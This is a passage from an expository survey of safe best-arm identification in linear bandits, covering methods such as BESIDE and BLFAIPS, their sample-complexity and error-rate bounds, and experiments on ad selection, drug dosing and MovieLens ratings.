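‖x‖²_{V_p⁻¹}/(|b − aᵀx| + v + s + ε)²

to the difficulty of the safety part. Here v is the amount by which x exceeds the limit, s is the reward it loses compared with the best action that has a safety margin of at least ε, and ε is the tolerance. A similar expression for comparing rewards uses ‖x − x*‖ and leaves out |b − aᵀx|. The terms in the denominator are added, so one large term is enough to make an action cheap to rule out. For the third type of ad, the sum is 0.42 + ε instead of the 0.02 + ε that it would be without s.

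The learner needs both kinds of test. Suppose it must choose between (1/4, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/2 + α) for some small α. The first coordinate is the reward, and an action is safe if its second coordinate is at most 1/2 + α/2. The second action has the higher reward but is slightly unsafe. A learner that plans its tests only to compare the two rewards puts nearly all of them on the first coordinate, which gives it no information about safety. Camilleri and colleagues prove that such a learner can need on the order of 1/ε³ tests, while BESIDE needs on the order of 1/ε².

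When the learner can test every candidate, BESIDE needs at most about

(d/ε²)(log(m|𝒳|) + log(1/δ))

tests for m limits. In the worst case, finding the best safe action is therefore no harder than finding the best action without any limits. However, the final answer may exceed each limit by ε. A platform that cannot accept this should give BESIDE the lower limit b − ε, and may then miss an action that lies closer than ε to the real limit.

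In a simulation with up to 100 actions, BESIDE needed up to about half as many tests as a method that first checked the safety of every action. A simplified version also chose which people's records to label to train an income classifier, with a limit on the share of the classifier's positive predictions that were wrong. It needed about half as many labels as random selection to reach a given error share. This is useful evidence from real data, but BESIDE's guarantee does not cover the simplified version.

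All these methods assume that the list contains a safe action. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) shows that checking this can require on the order of K/Γ² tests when only one of K separate actions is safe and its safety margin is Γ. The learner may have to try every action several times before it finds the safe one.

### A fixed number of tests

If the test period ends on a set date, the learner cannot keep going until it is confident. Bian and Tan study how fast the probability of a wrong answer can fall as the number of tests T grows. They assume Gaussian noise, with standard deviations σ_r for rewards and σ_c for safety costs, and a unique best safe action. To leading order, the error falls like exp(−ΓT). The exponent Γ depends on which mistake is easiest to make:

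| Action x | Mistake | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, earns more than x* | x looks safe | (aᵀx − b)²/(2σ_c²‖x‖²) |
| Safe, earns less than x* | x looks better than x* | (θᵀ(x* − x))²/(2σ_r²‖x − x*‖²) |
| Unsafe, earns less than x* | both at once | sum of the two exponents above |
| x* itself | x* looks unsafe | (b − aᵀx*)²/(2σ_c²‖x*‖²) |

The lengths are again weighted by V_p⁻¹. For a given division of tests p, the smallest exponent on the list determines the error, and Γ is the maximum of this smallest exponent over all p.

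The learner mistakenly picks an action that is both unsafe and inferior only if the action looks both safe and better than x*. The reward and cost noise are independent, so the probabilities of these two errors multiply and their exponents add. This is slightly better than relying only on whichever is easier to show, that the action is unsafe or that it is inferior, but it at most doubles the exponent.

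For the three ads with σ_r = σ_c = 0.1, Γ is about 1.26, so each extra test eventually cuts the error by a factor of about 3.5. Under the best plan, 16% of the tests go to the first type, 63% to the second and 21% to the third. If the third type earned 0.6 instead of 0.1, the platform could rule it out only by showing that it is unsafe. Γ would fall to about 0.005, and halving the error would take about 140 tests.

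**The algorithm.** The learner can't calculate the best plan because it depends on θ and a. BLFAIPS (best linear feasible arm identification with posterior sampling) approaches it through a game between two procedures, one that looks for the most plausible way to be wrong and one that chooses tests to rule it out. In each round it

1. estimates θ and a and finds the action that currently looks best among those that look safe;
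2. draws a random pair of vectors from a widened posterior distribution, keeping only pairs under which some other action would be the right answer;
3. tests an action drawn from its current test probabilities, mixed with a share t^(−1/4) of tests that cover all directions;
4. raises the probability of testing actions whose reward or cost differs most between the estimates and the random pair.

Step 4 uses AdaHedge, an existing method that sets its own learning rate. After T rounds, the learner draws a final pair of vectors from the posterior and recommends the best safe action under that pair. Step 2 can become slow if the learner redraws until a pair qualifies, because pairs that contradict the answer become rarer as evidence for it accumulates.

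**What "asymptotically optimal" means here.** Bian and Tan prove that, with probability 1, the posterior probability of a wrong recommendation falls at the rate Γ as T goes to infinity, and that no way of dividing the tests makes it fall faster. This probability measures the doubt that remains after one run, not the fraction of campaigns that would end with the wrong ad. Unlucky noise can leave a learner confident in an unsafe ad, and such runs, though rare, may dominate the average over many campaigns. The proof also relies on events guaranteed only with probability at least 1 − 28/T, so it doesn't show that the fraction of wrong campaigns falls exponentially. The theorem also doesn't give how large T must be before the rate applies.

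The main experiment has θ = (1, 0), a = (0, 1), b = 0.5 and five actions. The best safe action is (1, 0). The closest alternative is (cos α, sin α), which for α = 0.1 is also safe and has a reward only 0.005 lower. The two differ mostly in the second coordinate, so testing (0, 1) is a good way to distinguish them, even though it is unsafe and has zero reward. Over 2,000 tests and 50 repetitions, BLFAIPS identified the best action more often than versions of Thompson sampling adapted to the constraint. It also converged faster on random problems with up to 50 actions and 50 dimensions.

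Bian and Tan then used film ratings from MovieLens. The task was to find, among 20 popular films, the one with the highest MovieLens rating that scored below 7.5 on IMDb. BLFAIPS was again more accurate over 5,000 tests. The IMDb limit doesn't represent any harm, so the experiment is better evidence about the statistics than about safe recommendation. Fifty repetitions are also too few to measure error rates far below 2%, where differences in Γ would matter most.

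### When every test has to be safe

In the setting of Wang and colleagues, a scientist compares d drugs and may choose the dose in each test. She knows a low safe dose of each drug and wants to find the one with the greatest effect at its highest safe dose. If drug i has effect θ_i and toxicity a_i per unit of dose, that greatest effect is bθ_i/a_i when nothing else limits the dose. The number of tests must be at least of order

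Σ (1 + (θ_*/a_*)² + (θ_i/a_i)²)/Δ_i²,

where the star marks the best drug, Δ_i is the difference in greatest safe effect and the sum covers the other drugs. The two ratios are the price of finding out where the limit lies. If the platform could buy as many slots as it liked for either of the original two types of ad, the greatest safe rewards would be 0.5 and 1. The sum would be about 35, compared with 4 without the ratios.

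This lower bound holds even for a learner that may use any safe dose from the start. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues starts from low doses and raises them as it learns, yet it matches the bound up to logarithms and lower-order terms when every drug is unsafe at its maximum dose. So in this setting, staying safe requires little extra testing, at least when the drugs are hard to tell apart. But the lower-order terms can be large. One of them is 1/b⁸, which is about 1,500 for b = 0.4.

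Shang and colleagues show more clearly how much safety slows learning when actions share features. Like Safe-LUCB, their learner starts with scaled-down actions known to be safe. It then estimates how far each one can safely be scaled up before it focuses on finding the best. In their theorem, the length of the initial phase grows roughly like 1/ε², where ε is the required precision.

| Method | Tests before stopping | Unsafe tests |
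|---|---|---|
| Ignores the limit | 1,915 | 93.5% |
| Respects the limit | 4,254 | 0% |

This problem was designed so that the most informative action is safe only up to half scale, where a test gives a quarter as much information as at full scale. The results are averages over only 10 runs on one problem with four actions, so the effect of the safety limit could be quite different on other problems.

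### A test period or continuous learning?

Shang and colleagues write that how best to choose an ad display depends on the business. Their clearest example of when to use a test period is a telecoms company setting the power of its base stations. The cost of the trial hardly matters over years of operation, but customers must have a minimum quality of service throughout.

An advertiser is in a similar position if it has a few finished ads, will run the winner unchanged for months, and has to get each change approved. Camilleri and colleagues mention an advertiser choosing among bidding strategies that must stay within a budget or avoid over-targeting a demographic group. A long commitment calls for a small δ, since a wrong choice does damage every day, but making δ much smaller takes relatively few extra tests. In the three-ad example, reducing δ from 5% to 0.001% raises the number of tests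 from 25 to 63.

Continuous learning is better for a recommender whose videos and users change daily, because the winner of a test would soon be out of date. It also suits a platform that can adjust its mix of ads freely. Other mixes then earn almost as much as the best one, so identifying the best exactly could take an unlimited number of tests, while a learner that keeps adjusting loses little by being slightly wrong. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) studies how to identify the best mix of a finite list of actions. The difficulty depends on which constraints are active, and the learner can only estimate the constraints.

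It also matters who the tests could harm. If an advertiser tests on the public, methods that apply the limit only to the final answer may expose many people to ads that exceed it. The advertiser could use a paid panel instead, but panel members may complain less than ordinary viewers.

A platform can use what it learns in a test period for more than one campaign. When Lindner and colleagues changed the car's goal or blocked the road ahead in the driving simulator, the learned constraint still worked, while a penalty for bad driving needed a new weight each time. An advertiser that has measured complaint rates could likewise reuse them when the value of a click changes, as long as its audience stays the same.
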